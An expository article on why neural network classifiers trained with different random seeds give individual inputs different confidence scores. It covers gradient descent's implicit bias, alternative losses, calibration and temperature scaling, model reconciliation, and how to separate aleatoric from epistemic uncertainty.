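Gradient descent is the basic training procedure behind most neural networks. At each step it moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this leads when a linear classifier can label all its training data correctly. With small enough steps, and from any starting point, the weights after t steps are

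w(t) = ŵ × ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin vector, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a logit difference of at least 1 in favor of the correct class. Its direction makes the smallest training margin as large as possible. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the length of the weight vector grows without limit, like ln t, while its direction converges to that of ŵ.

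The examples closest to the boundary almost entirely determine the direction of the weights. Late in training, each example contributes a gradient of size about exp(−c × m), where c is the scale and m is the example's margin. At a scale of 10, an example with a margin of 0.5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 1.

Both processes are very slow. Going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles ln t, from 6.9 to 13.8. The error in the direction shrinks like 1/ln t, so it falls by about half over the same period, while the training loss falls roughly a thousandfold. A tiny training loss is therefore poor evidence that the weights have settled.

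*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) studies the direction and scale of the weights separately. In simulations, the direction came close to its limit early in training, while the scale was still growing. Bao proves a weaker result. For inputs of length at most 1, the guaranteed early cosine between the weights and their limiting direction is typically about the square root of the smallest training margin. If that margin is 0.25, the guaranteed cosine is 0.5, so the weights may still point 60 degrees away from their limiting direction.

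Runs of equal length tend to reach a similar scale. A difference in scale moves all two-class scores towards 0.5 or all of them away from it, without changing the order of the inputs. Temperature scaling can offset this with one correction to the whole model. Differences in scale therefore cannot explain why an X-ray in Zech and colleagues' study moved from the 48th percentile to the 95th. The margin of that X-ray must have changed relative to the margins of the others.

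### Two runs that fit the same photographs

Soudry and colleagues' theorem allows such changes, even though it shows that the weights converge to the same direction from every starting point. Training never reaches that limit, and a score depends on the actual values of the weights, not just their direction.

In a small invented example, photographs have two features, and the training set consists of one cat at (1, 0) and one dog at (−1, 0). Run A ends with weights of 6.4 and 4.8, and run B with 6.4 and −4.8. Both runs have a scale of 8, a margin of 0.8 on the training photographs and a training loss of 0.0017, so there is no basis in the training data for preferring either. A new photograph with features 0.3125 and 0.25 has a margin of 0.4 in run A and 0.1 in run B, so its cat score is 0.96 in run A and 0.69 in run B.

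Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the weights. The second feature is zero in both training photographs, so the second weight never changes, and 4.8 and −4.8 are the random values the runs started with. These values are unrealistically large for a single weight, but a real photograph has thousands of features, and the effects of many small weights left unchanged by training can add up.

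The best direction for these two photographs is (1, 0), and both runs approach it only because the first weight keeps growing. After about 600 times as many steps, that weight reaches 12.8. The scores of the new photograph are then 0.99 and 0.94, much closer together than before, but the logit differences are 5.2 and 2.8, still exactly 2.4 apart.

The same freedom exists in larger models. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) points out that when inputs have more features than there are training examples, infinitely many directions label all the examples correctly. More generally, we can take any function that fits the training data and add a second function that is zero at every training example. The training loss stays the same, but the logits of a new photograph can change by any amount. A flexible network can represent a vast number of such additions.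 Which one a run learns depends on its starting weights and the path it takes during training, both of which vary with the seed.

For deep networks, even the guarantee about the direction is weaker. The main results cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the logits by a fixed power of that factor. For example, doubling every weight in a simple three-layer network without offsets multiplies the logits by eight. Once a homogeneous network reaches a low enough loss, its weights converge in direction to a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Vardi explains that such a point need not be a maximum, or even a local one. The results also don't guarantee that two runs converge to the same point.

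Many image classifiers are not homogeneous, because they contain residual connections, which let signals skip layers. Vardi listed non-homogeneous networks as an open problem in 2022. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a broad class of them. Its theorem uses the exponential loss, exp(−d) for a correctly labelled example, which is nearly the same as cross-entropy when the loss is small. The length of the weight vector grows like the M-th root of ln t, and the logits scale roughly as the M-th power of that length, so the logits again grow like ln t.

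All of this applies to very long training, and real training stops much earlier. Vardi describes an analysis of a special type of deep linear network trained only until its loss reached a fixed value, such as 10⁻¹⁰. Even at such a low loss, the size of the starting weights determined the kind of solution the network reached.

### Why near-certain scores look stable

The two-photograph example ended with similar scores and very different logits because the sigmoid curve is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. Differentiating the sigmoid gives a slope of p(1 − p), so for moderate differences between runs

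standard deviation of p ≈ p(1 − p) × standard deviation of d

We can check the rule against the five cat scores. Their logit differences have a mean of 1.61, which corresponds to a score of 0.83, and a standard deviation of 1.30. The rule gives a standard deviation of 0.18 for the scores, and the actual value is 0.17. The approximation gets worse as the spread grows, because the curve bends.

Here is what a change of 1 in the logit difference does at various scores.

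| Score | p(1 − p) | Score if d is 1 lower | Score if d is 1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.973 | 0.996 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.9973 | 0.9996 |

A score of 0.99 is about 25 times less sensitive than a score of 0.50 to the same small change in the logits, so small variation in near-certain scores is weak evidence that the models agree. In Miller and Blume's simulation with 5,000 training cases, the seed-only spread was 0.051 for patients with a true risk above 0.9 and 0.093 for those between 0.4 and 0.5. If the scores in the two groups were typically around 0.95 and 0.45, dividing each spread by the sensitivity at that score gives logit spreads of roughly 1.1 and 0.4, which means the logits varied more in the high-risk group even though the scores varied less.

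The rule also shows how longer training affects the variation. Since d = c × m, a larger scale c magnifies differences in margin between runs, but it also pushes the score towards the flat part of the curve. Take an input whose margin averages 0.2 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At a scale of 2, its score is about 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.024. At a scale of 8, these become 0.83 and 0.056, and at a scale of 20, 0.98 and 0.018. If the scale grows while the margins stay fixed, the variation peaks when the score is about 0.82.

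That decline depends on the runs predicting the same label. If an input has a margin of 0.1 in one run and −0.1 in another, a scale of 2 gives scores of 0.55 and 0.45, and a scale of 20 gives 0.88 and 0.12. Longer training, by increasing the scale, then widens the gap between the scores from 0.10 to 0.76, and the two runs predict opposite labels with high confidence.

### How much of the blame belongs to cross-entropy

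Cross-entropy permits all this, but it is not enough to cause it. Logistic regression, which is the linear classifier described above trained with cross-entropy, can be made completely free of seed variation. The usual method is to add a penalty on large weights:

total loss = average cross-entropy + (λ/2) × c²

where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Wu and colleagues note that this total has exactly one minimum. Any procedure that finds it gives the same weights, and so the same score for every input, from any starting point and with any data order. The penalty makes very large scales expensive and also pulls every weight towards zero unless the training data support it.

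In the example with two photographs, changing the training method has these effects on the new photograph:

| Training method | First weight | Second weight | Result in runs A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.4 | 4.8 or −4.8 | scores of 0.96 and 0.69 |
| Cross-entropy, about 600 times as many steps | 12.8 | 4.8 or −4.8 | scores of 0.99 and 0.94 |
| Cross-entropy with target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.8 or −4.8 | scores of 0.87 and 0.37 |
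| Cross-entropy with a penalty of λ = 0.01, solved exactly | 3.4 | 0 | scores of 0.74 and 0.74 |
| Square loss with targets of 1 and −1 | 1 | 4.8 or −4.8 | raw outputs of 1.51 and −0.89 |

Only the penalty removes the disagreement. Training towards less extreme targets, or with a different loss, makes the first weight converge to a finite value but leaves the second at its initial value. In this example, this makes the disagreement worse, because the first weight stops growing before it can outweigh the second.

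Seed variation therefore appears only when the outcome depends on the starting weights or on the path that training takes. This can happen when the training data leave a direction undetermined, as in the example. It can also happen when training uses random batches and stops before reaching the minimum, as probably happened in Miller and Blume's logistic regression. Neural networks also have a non-convex loss, which can have many separate low points, so runs with different seeds can settle in different ones. Developers commonly train networks with a weight penalty, called weight decay, but it does not guarantee a unique solution when the loss is non-convex.

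### Stopping early

A common alternative to a penalty is to stop training before the scale has grown too far. Wu and colleagues analyse this approach for logistic regression with noisy labels and at least as many features as examples. In this setting, the true probability of a label is often well below 1, yet the model can fit every training label perfectly.

They measure calibration error as the average squared difference between an input's score and its true probability. This is much stricter than ordinary calibration, which only requires scores to be right on average within a group of inputs. They prove that this error goes to zero as the training set grows if gradient descent stops at the right time. If training continues indefinitely, the error stays above a positive constant and the expected cross-entropy on new data becomes infinite. In their simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000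 examples, the loss on new data first fell, then rose as the model began to fit every training label.

A small error of this strict kind also limits the variation between runs, because two scores close to the true probability must be close to each other. If two runs each have an error of 0.0025, the typical (root mean square) difference between their scores cannot exceed 0.10. But low variation between runs does not guarantee a small error. If training continued forever, the runs would converge in direction, and almost every new input would eventually get a score near 0 or near 1, the same one in every run. These nearly identical scores would express more certainty than the noisy labels justify.

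The right stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice. Wu and colleagues present the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a practical algorithm. They also start gradient descent from zero and use all the data at every step, so their set-up has no seed, whereas networks need random starting weights. Stopping early is only loosely equivalent to adding a penalty. For matching settings, the two solutions can point up to 45 degrees apart, and one can be more than three times as long as the other. Early stopping limits the scale, but it does not remove the influence of the starting weights, as solving the penalized problem exactly does.

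### Square loss and squentropy

If unlimited growth of the logits contributes to the variation, a loss with a finite target might reduce it. Square loss penalises the squared distance between each output and its target, usually 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. But as Vardi explains, when a linear model has many solutions with zero square loss, gradient descent converges to the one nearest its starting weights. Square loss therefore fixes the scale of the outputs on the training data, but it can permanently preserve the influence of the seed.

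The experimental evidence somewhat favours square loss, but it concerns accuracy rather than confidence. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, trained networks for text, speech and images with both losses, using five random starts for each. They report that accuracy or error rate varied less with square loss on 21 of 28 tasks, but the standard deviations they publish are smaller with square loss in only 19 of 29 comparisons, larger in nine and equal in one. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of one network's accuracy was 0.18 percentage points with square loss and 0.48 with cross-entropy. For one of the networks that judged whether two questions mean the same, it was 0.46 with square loss and 0.16 with cross-entropy.

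Squentropy combines the two losses. Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, define it for an example with correct class y as

squentropy = −ln p_y + (1/(n − 1)) × Σ zₖ²

where n is the number of classes and the sum covers the logits of the wrong classes. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second pulls the wrong-class logits towards zero, where cross-entropy alone would let them drift downwards without limit. The logit of the correct class can still grow indefinitely, so squentropy has no finite optimum either. Part of what it adds also makes no difference to the scores, because shifting all the logits of an input by the same amount leaves its softmax scores unchanged.

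Even so, squentropy slowed the growth in scale. In three image classifiers, the last layer's weights stayed much smaller throughout training than with cross-entropy. Accuracy also varied less between runs on most tasks. On CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs), its standard deviation over five random initializations was 0.16 points with squentropy and 0.43 with cross-entropy. On a dataset of house numbers, it was slightly larger with squentropy, at 0.28 points compared with 0.25.

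If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value measured from five runs, so only the overall pattern across tasks provides much evidence. A more basic problem is that neither study compares how much individual scores vary between runs under the different losses, and these scores can vary even when accuracy is stable.

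### Soft labels

Another approach keeps cross-entropy and changes the labels. An ordinary label puts all the probability on one class, so the loss on a single example keeps falling as the logit difference grows. A soft label divides the probability between classes. If 70% of people read a digit as a 4 and 30% as a 9, the loss on that digit is lowest when the model gives the 4 a score of 0.70 and the 9 a score of 0.30, which corresponds to a logit difference of 0.85.

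Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, tested this on handwritten digits and on computer-generated images that blend two digits. For each image, an average of six people, from a total of 480, answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio trained three small networks with six seeds each, once on the soft labels and once on the majority label alone. The most likely class is the same under both schemes, so the comparison separates the effect of soft labels from the effect of correcting wrong labels.

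For the generated images on which people disagreed, networks trained on majority labels gave the labelled digit an average score of 0.73, with a spread of 0.03. With soft labels, the average was 0.61 and the spread was 0.005, about one-sixth as large. This is mainly evidence about the shared scale of the scores, because an average over many images can stay steady while individual scores move in opposite directions.

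Pavlovic and colleagues also report the variability of individual images' scores, which was visibly lower with soft labels. Their formula takes the standard deviation of a score over epochs (passes through the training data), not over seeds, and they applied it to the last five epochs of all six runs. They found that each network's predictions hardly changed between successive epochs by that stage, with either kind of label, and concluded that the variability comes from differences between seeds. This inference is reasonable, though a standard deviation over seeds alone would have been a more direct measure.

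Accuracy, by contrast, was less steady with soft labels in the best of the three networks. On test images of the same ambiguous kind, it rose from 60.7% with majority labels to 65.1% with soft labels, but its standard deviation over seeds also rose, from 1.5 to 2.2 points. The accuracy figures come from separate runs that stopped early, so the comparison is not exact. There is still reason to doubt that the steadier accuracies found with square loss and squentropy mean steadier scores.

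The networks were deliberately small and the main task was simple. A follow-up used four larger and more varied architectures on CIFAR-S, a set of everyday photographs with probability labels from people, and again found less variability across seeds with soft labels. Pavlovic and colleagues call these results initial and say they need further validation.

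## Why good calibration does not remove the variation

Developers often calibrate a model when its softmax scores are unreliable, so that the scores match how often its predictions are correct. This can remove differences in overall confidence between runs, but two perfectly calibrated models can still give the same person very different scores.

### Calibration describes groups of inputs

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the inputs that get a confidence of p, it labels a fraction p correctly. For every p between 0 and 1,

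P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The definition of calibration does not specify which 80. It is also impossible to check a score of 0.8 against a single photograph, because the photograph either shows a cat or doesn't.

Few inputs have exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort them into bins. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is then

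ECE = Σ (share of inputs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 600 of 1,000 photographs a confidence of 0.95 and the other 400 a confidence of 0.65. If it labels 540 of the 600 correctly (90%) and 260 of the 400 (65%), its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03.

Errors within a bin can cancel out. A model that is right 75% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.75 has an ECE of zero, although its scores do not distinguish easy photographs from hard ones.

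### Two calibrated models that disagree

A hypothetical hospital wants to predict which patients will recover within a month. Its patients fall into four groups of equal size, A, B, C and D, with different true recovery rates. Model 1 has learned to separate A and B from C and D, while Model 2 has learned to separate A and C from B and D.

| Group | True recovery rate | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
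|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.675 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.675 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Model 1 gives a score of 0.825 to groups A and B, whose combined recovery rate is (0.90 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.825. It gives 0.675 to C and D, whose combined rate is (0.75 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.675. The same calculation applies to model 2 with B and C swapped.

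The usual performance figures are identical too. Both models predict recovery for every patient, so churn between them is zero, and both are right 75% of the time with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.547. But every patient in B and C, half of the total, gets a confidence of 0.825 from one model and 0.675 from the other.

Recalibrating either model cannot close this gap. Model 1 gives groups A and B the same score, so any recalibration that uses only that score must also give them the same new score. The only calibrated score for the two groups combined is 0.825.

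A model that gave each group its true recovery rate would have a lower loss, 0.531, but calibration alone does not require those predictions. However the patients are divided into groups, a model that predicts each group's average recovery rate is calibrated. Many different models are therefore calibrated, and they can give the same patient different predictions.

Du, Ngo and Wu (2024) prove a related result in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, using a similar example with four groups. Their two models are calibrated for decisions, meaning that among the people for whom a model recommends the same action, its average score is close to the average outcome. The models still recommend opposite actions for two of the four groups, which together can make up almost half of the population.

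*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) describes a similar effect in a mathematical model of classifier training. It compares two classifiers trained with penalties of different strength. After recalibration, the two were very similarly calibrated, but among inputs with the same score, the optimal probability varied less under one classifier than under the other. This is evidence that similar calibration can hide differences between classifiers, but it doesn't show how much retraining changes them, because the two differed in penalty and not in seed.

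### What temperature scaling corrects

Temperature scaling is the most popular way to recalibrate a neural network. It works as follows:

1. Train the network and then leave its weights alone.
2. Compute its logits on labelled examples that it did not see in training.
3. Find the number T, the temperature, that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on those examples when T divides every logit.
4. Divide the logits of every future input by the same T before applying softmax.

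A temperature above 1 makes the scores less extreme, and one below 1 does the opposite. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted label never changes.

Temperature scaling can correct much of a network's miscalibration by adjusting a single number. Guo and colleagues report that it reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 161-layer network on ImageNet from 6.28% to 1.99%. More flexible methods often did worse. One that recomputed each logit from all the others raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.49%, because it had too many parameters to fit reliably on the held-out data.

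Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, explain why the temperature T is so easy to fit. The loss has a single minimum as a function of 1/T, as long as the model mislabels at least one held-out example. If it mislabels none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero and every confidence approaches 1, for the same reason that the scale of the logits can grow without limit in training. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 in this case.

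If two runs differ only in scale, temperature scaling makes their scores match on every photograph. The photograph with a margin of 0.2, for example, got 0.73 at a scale of 5 and 0.88 at a scale of 10. If a scale of 4 fits the held-out examples best, the fitted temperatures are 1.25 and 2.5, and both runs give the photograph a score of 0.69.

Differences in margin remain after temperature scaling. In the earlier example with two training photographs, runs A and B had the same scale but gave a new photograph scores of 0.96 and 0.69. With a temperature of 2 in both runs, the scores become 0.83 and 0.60. Making the two scores equal would require a temperature four times as high in run A as in run B, which would distort run A's scores for everything else.

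With two classes, temperature scaling also preserves each run's ranking of inputs, so it cannot undo the changes in rank between runs in Zech and colleagues' X-ray study.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order of inputs by confidence. Logits of (4, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.965, and logits of (3, 0, −20) give 0.953. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.787 and 0.818, so the second input now has the higher confidence. The change depends on how the logits of the losing classes are spread out. This reordering does not bring two runs into agreement, because a single temperature cannot correct each input separately.

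Temperature scaling has no effect in the hospital example. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the best temperature, the average loss on the held-out data equals the average loss expected if the model's scores were the true probabilities. A perfectly calibrated model already meets this condition, so the best temperature for both hospital models is 1.

Temperature scaling is still worth doing before comparing runs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to compare models, because differences in overall confidence can hide other differences in calibration. The same reasoning applies to runs with different seeds. If a researcher first fits a temperature to each run, the remaining score variation is mostly the kind that no global correction can remove.

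### The case that variation is inevitable and harmless

In *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan (2023) makes a serious argument that variation between runs should cause little concern, because it follows from a kind of calibration that neural networks are known to have and it hardly affects average performance.

Calibration here refers to the votes of many training runs. If we train a network many times, we can record, for each test image, the share of runs that label it "dog". The votes are calibrated if, among the images that 30% to 40% of the runs label "dog", 30% to 40% are dogs. A run counts as one vote whether it gives "dog" a softmax score of 0.51 or 0.99, so this share is not an average of softmax scores.

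If every run gave the same labels, each label would get either all of the votes or none. Such votes could be calibrated only if the runs never made a mistake. So if the runs do make mistakes and their votes are calibrated, the runs must disagree on some inputs.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, had already worked out how much they must disagree. For two classes, let q be the share of runs that label an image "cat". Two runs picked at random disagree if the first says "cat" and the second "dog", or the other way round, so

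probability of disagreement = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Now consider all the images with the same q. If the votes are calibrated, a fraction q of these images show cats, and a random run mislabels each of them with probability 1 − q. The remaining fraction 1 − q show dogs, and a random run mislabels each of those with probability q. Therefore

expected error = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

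The disagreement rate between two runs and the error rate of a single run are equal for every q, so they are also equal on average over all images. For example, with 100 images and q = 0.8, two runs disagree on 32 images on average. A single run also mislabels 32 on average, 16 of the 80 cats and 16 of the 20 dogs.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, two training runs disagreed about as often as each was wrong, although their error rates would have allowed up to twice as much disagreement. They trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 times for each source of randomness. When only the initial weights varied, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement 30.7%. When only the data order varied, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. A developer could therefore estimate a network's error rate by training it twice and comparing the two runs' predictions on new images, without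 knowing the correct labels.

Other measurements partly agree. On CIFAR-10, Bhojanapalli and colleagues' 32-layer networks had an error rate of about 8.3% and a churn of 8.0%. Their ImageNet networks were wrong on about 24% of images but disagreed on only 15.2%, so their votes cannot have been well calibrated. Calibrated votes are an observed tendency that neither Jiang and colleagues nor Jordan derives from the way networks are trained.

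### Why average accuracy hardly changes

Jordan's evidence that the variation does little harm comes from about 350,000 trained networks. Across fully trained runs, accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points above average on the other half. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited test set.

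Each run makes its mistakes almost independently from image to image. Of 60,000 runs, 36.2% labelled one test image correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the runs would label both correctly, and 21.83% did. So over thousands of images, a run's chance successes and chance errors nearly balance out.

This leads to a simple formula. For one image with a vote share of q, the variance of a run's error is q(1 − q), which is half of the disagreement rate. If the votes are calibrated, the average of this variance over all images is half of the error rate. For n independent images,

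variance of test accuracy ≈ (error rate) / (2n)

An error rate of 8% on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. In the revised version of *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10 and found that it explained 99.6% of the differences between tasks.

There are exceptions, in which some runs really are better than others. Jordan describes one of them as a caveat to the original title, which called the variation "harmless and inevitable". For ImageNet networks, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. For BERT-Large, a language model, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, it was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base.

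### Labels, votes and scores

Jordan's results on average accuracy in ordinary conditions are convincing. But they concern labels, so, like churn, they don't capture how far individual scores move between runs. The theorem puts neither a lower nor an upper bound on that movement.

Each model's scores in the hospital example are perfectly calibrated, but if half of all runs produce model 1 and half produce model 2, the votes are not. Every run predicts recovery for every patient, and only 75% recover. Disagreement is zero while the error rate is 25%, so the theorem does not apply. Half of the patients still have a score that depends on the run.

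This also weakens the claim that variation is inevitable. Suppose a better training procedure gave every group its true recovery rate in every run. The scores would be calibrated and would never vary, but every vote would still be for recovery, so the votes would be as badly calibrated as before. Removing variation between runs can spoil the calibration of the votes without harming the calibration of the scores. Someone who uses one model's scores has no reason to preserve the calibration of the votes.

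Jiang and colleagues note that their theorem does cover softmax scores if a network draws its label at random with its scores as the probabilities. For hospital model 1, two labels drawn this way for the same patient would disagree 36.4% of the time, and a single label would be wrong equally often. But both labels come from the same model. Model 2 gives the same two figures, so they can't be used to detect that the models disagree about groups B and C.

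Whether the variation is "harmless" likewise depends on whose outcome one considers. The test image that 36.2% of runs label correctly adds almost nothing to the variation in average accuracy, because other images offset it. If it were a patient's scan, the diagnosis would depend on the random seed, and correct diagnoses for other patients would not help that patient.

### How disagreement can improve both models

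Equal average performance also does not mean that neither model can be improved. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that if two models differ substantially on many people, ordinary outcome data can show that at least one of them is wrong, and can be used to correct it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than a chosen gap ε. Stop if these people make up less than a chosen share α of the population.
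2. Divide them into those who get the higher score from model 1 and those who get it from model 2.
3. In each group, compare the actual frequency of the outcome with each model's average score.
4. Choose the model and group for which (group's share of the population) × (error)² is largest, and shift that model's scores in that group by the size of the error.
5. Start again with the corrected models.

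Within each group, one model's score is higher by more than ε, so the two average scores also differ by more than ε and cannot both be within ε/2 of the actual frequency. Each correction lowers the model's Brier score (its average squared error) by the group's share times the square of the correction, apart from a small rounding step. A Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the process must end.

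In the hospital example with ε = 0.05 and a small α, the models disagree on groups B and C. In group B, model 1 gives 0.825 and model 2 gives 0.675, while 75% of patients recover, so both are wrong by 0.075. The same is true in group C, with the models' scores swapped. After four corrections, both models give B and C a score of 0.75. Each model's Brier score falls from 0.1819 to 0.1791, halfway to the 0.1763 that the true rates would give.

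Groups A and D keep their wrong scores of 0.825 and 0.675 because the models' scores for them matched from the start. Roth and colleagues explicitly guarantee that the models will agree, not that their scores will be right. The corrected models are less calibrated than the originals. Their ECE rises from 0 to 0.0375 because A's score of 0.825 is no longer in the same bin as B's. They are still better models, with lower squared error and lower cross-entropy, which is a good reason not to judge a model by its ECE alone.

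### How much data the correction needs

The two models' scores are enough to find the disagreements, but correcting them requires labelled examples that neither model saw in training. In the hospital example, with 300 such patients from group B, a score of 0.825 would be three standard errors from the true rate of 0.75, which is usually enough to detect the mistake. Since B is a quarter of all patients, collecting those 300 would take about 1,200 new patients.

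The general guarantee is much more demanding. To leave at most a share 2α of the population in dispute, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have a number of new examples on the order of

log(1/δ) / (α³ε²)

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. With α and ε both at 0.1, the term 1/(α³ε²) is 100,000. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, it is 400 million. Roth and colleagues call the requirement remarkably small because it does not depend on how complex the models are, and a network with billions of weights needs no more than a small one. For a hospital with a few thousand records, it would still be out of reach. They mention an alternative that compares every pair of score values separately and needs on the order of log(1/δ) / (αε⁴) examples, which brings the second case down to 16 million.

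These are worst-case figures, and the procedure does far better in practice. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models for tasks such as predicting income, credit risk and reoffending. It finished in one to seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256, and it nearly always reduced disagreement to zero. But they counted two scores as disagreeing only if they differed by more than 0.2, so the gap of 0.15 in the hospital example would not have counted. Their pairs also differed in model type, training data or features, so none consisted of two neural networks that differed only in their seed.

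Du and colleagues construct cases in which the procedure makes the models' scores agree but makes decisions worse. For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient, one that never falls ill and one that always does, and a hospital treats anyone with a predicted risk above 0.5. Model 1 gives the two kinds risks of 0.4 and 0.2, and model 2 gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The procedure raises model 1's scores by 0.2, which makes the models identical and lowers model 1's Brier score from 0.40 to 0.36. Before this correction, a hospital using model 1 treated nobody, which was right for half of the patients. Afterwards it treats only the healthy patients, which is wrong for everyone. Du and colleagues propose an extra step that limits how much worse the decisions can become.

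Two models may still disagree about some people even after a successful reconciliation. Roth and colleagues imagine a person, Kasey, who is among the 1% still in dispute and has little reason to care that the models agree about everyone else. They answer that such cases are rare enough for a panel of experts to review, or for the decision-maker to use whichever score favours Kasey.

The procedure reconciles two models at a time, so with many runs the result depends on the order of the models, which is again an arbitrary choice. On one income dataset, Behzad and colleagues got a final squared error of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another.

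## What one score can and cannot say about uncertainty

A single score often cannot distinguish ambiguous inputs from inputs that the training data did not prepare the model for. Measuring how much an input's score changes from run to run can help to tell them apart.

### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar shoes

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates the difference with a network that reads handwritten digits. Some digits look halfway between a 1 and a 7. Even a perfect model would have to split the probability between the two classes, and more training examples would not change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the input.

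Now suppose the same network receives a clear photograph of a shoe. Its training data included no shoes, but softmax still makes it divide a total probability of 1 among the ten digits. Uncertainty that comes from too little relevant training data is called epistemic, and more data would reduce it. The shoe is an extreme case, an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data. A digit in a rare style of handwriting can also cause epistemic uncertainty.

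The two kinds of uncertainty require different responses. A hospital might order another test for a patient whose scan is ambiguous, but if the classifier is unfamiliar with that kind of scan, the hospital would do better to send it to a specialist and collect more examples for training.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for inputs that could have come from the training distribution. If a digit classifier gives an image of a shoe a score of 0.70 for the class 7, there is no true probability for that score to estimate.

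### Splitting the uncertainty of several runs

Mutual information, the measure of disagreement that Jain and Bates used, makes it possible to separate the two kinds when several runs are available. Rearranging its definition gives

entropy of the average scores = average entropy of the runs + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy measures how uncertain the individual runs' predictions are. Researchers usually interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

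Here are invented scores for the class "7" from five runs of a classifier that knows only 1s and 7s.

| | Ambiguous digit | Shoe |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the five runs | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.99, 0.93, 0.55, 0.52, 0.51 |
| Average score | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Average entropy of the runs | 0.611 | 0.477 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.134 |

The entropies are in nats (natural logarithms). All five runs label both images "7", so churn is zero. Because the labels agree, no score is below 0.50, and with an average score of 0.70 the mutual information cannot exceed 0.195. The shoe's 0.134 is about two-thirds of that maximum.

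A single run cannot show which column an image belongs to. If one run gives a score of 0.55, four more runs might also give about 0.55, or one of them might give 0.99. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) makes the same point with a digit whose top score is only 0.3. The model appears unsure, but if ten models all give the digit 0.3, there is little doubt about the score itself.

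Real disagreement can be much larger than in the table. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a case in which five interchangeable detectors gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 that a bird had grey legs. The mutual information is 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.69 for a yes-or-no question. This case was unusual, since the average over all such features was between 0.032 and 0.037.

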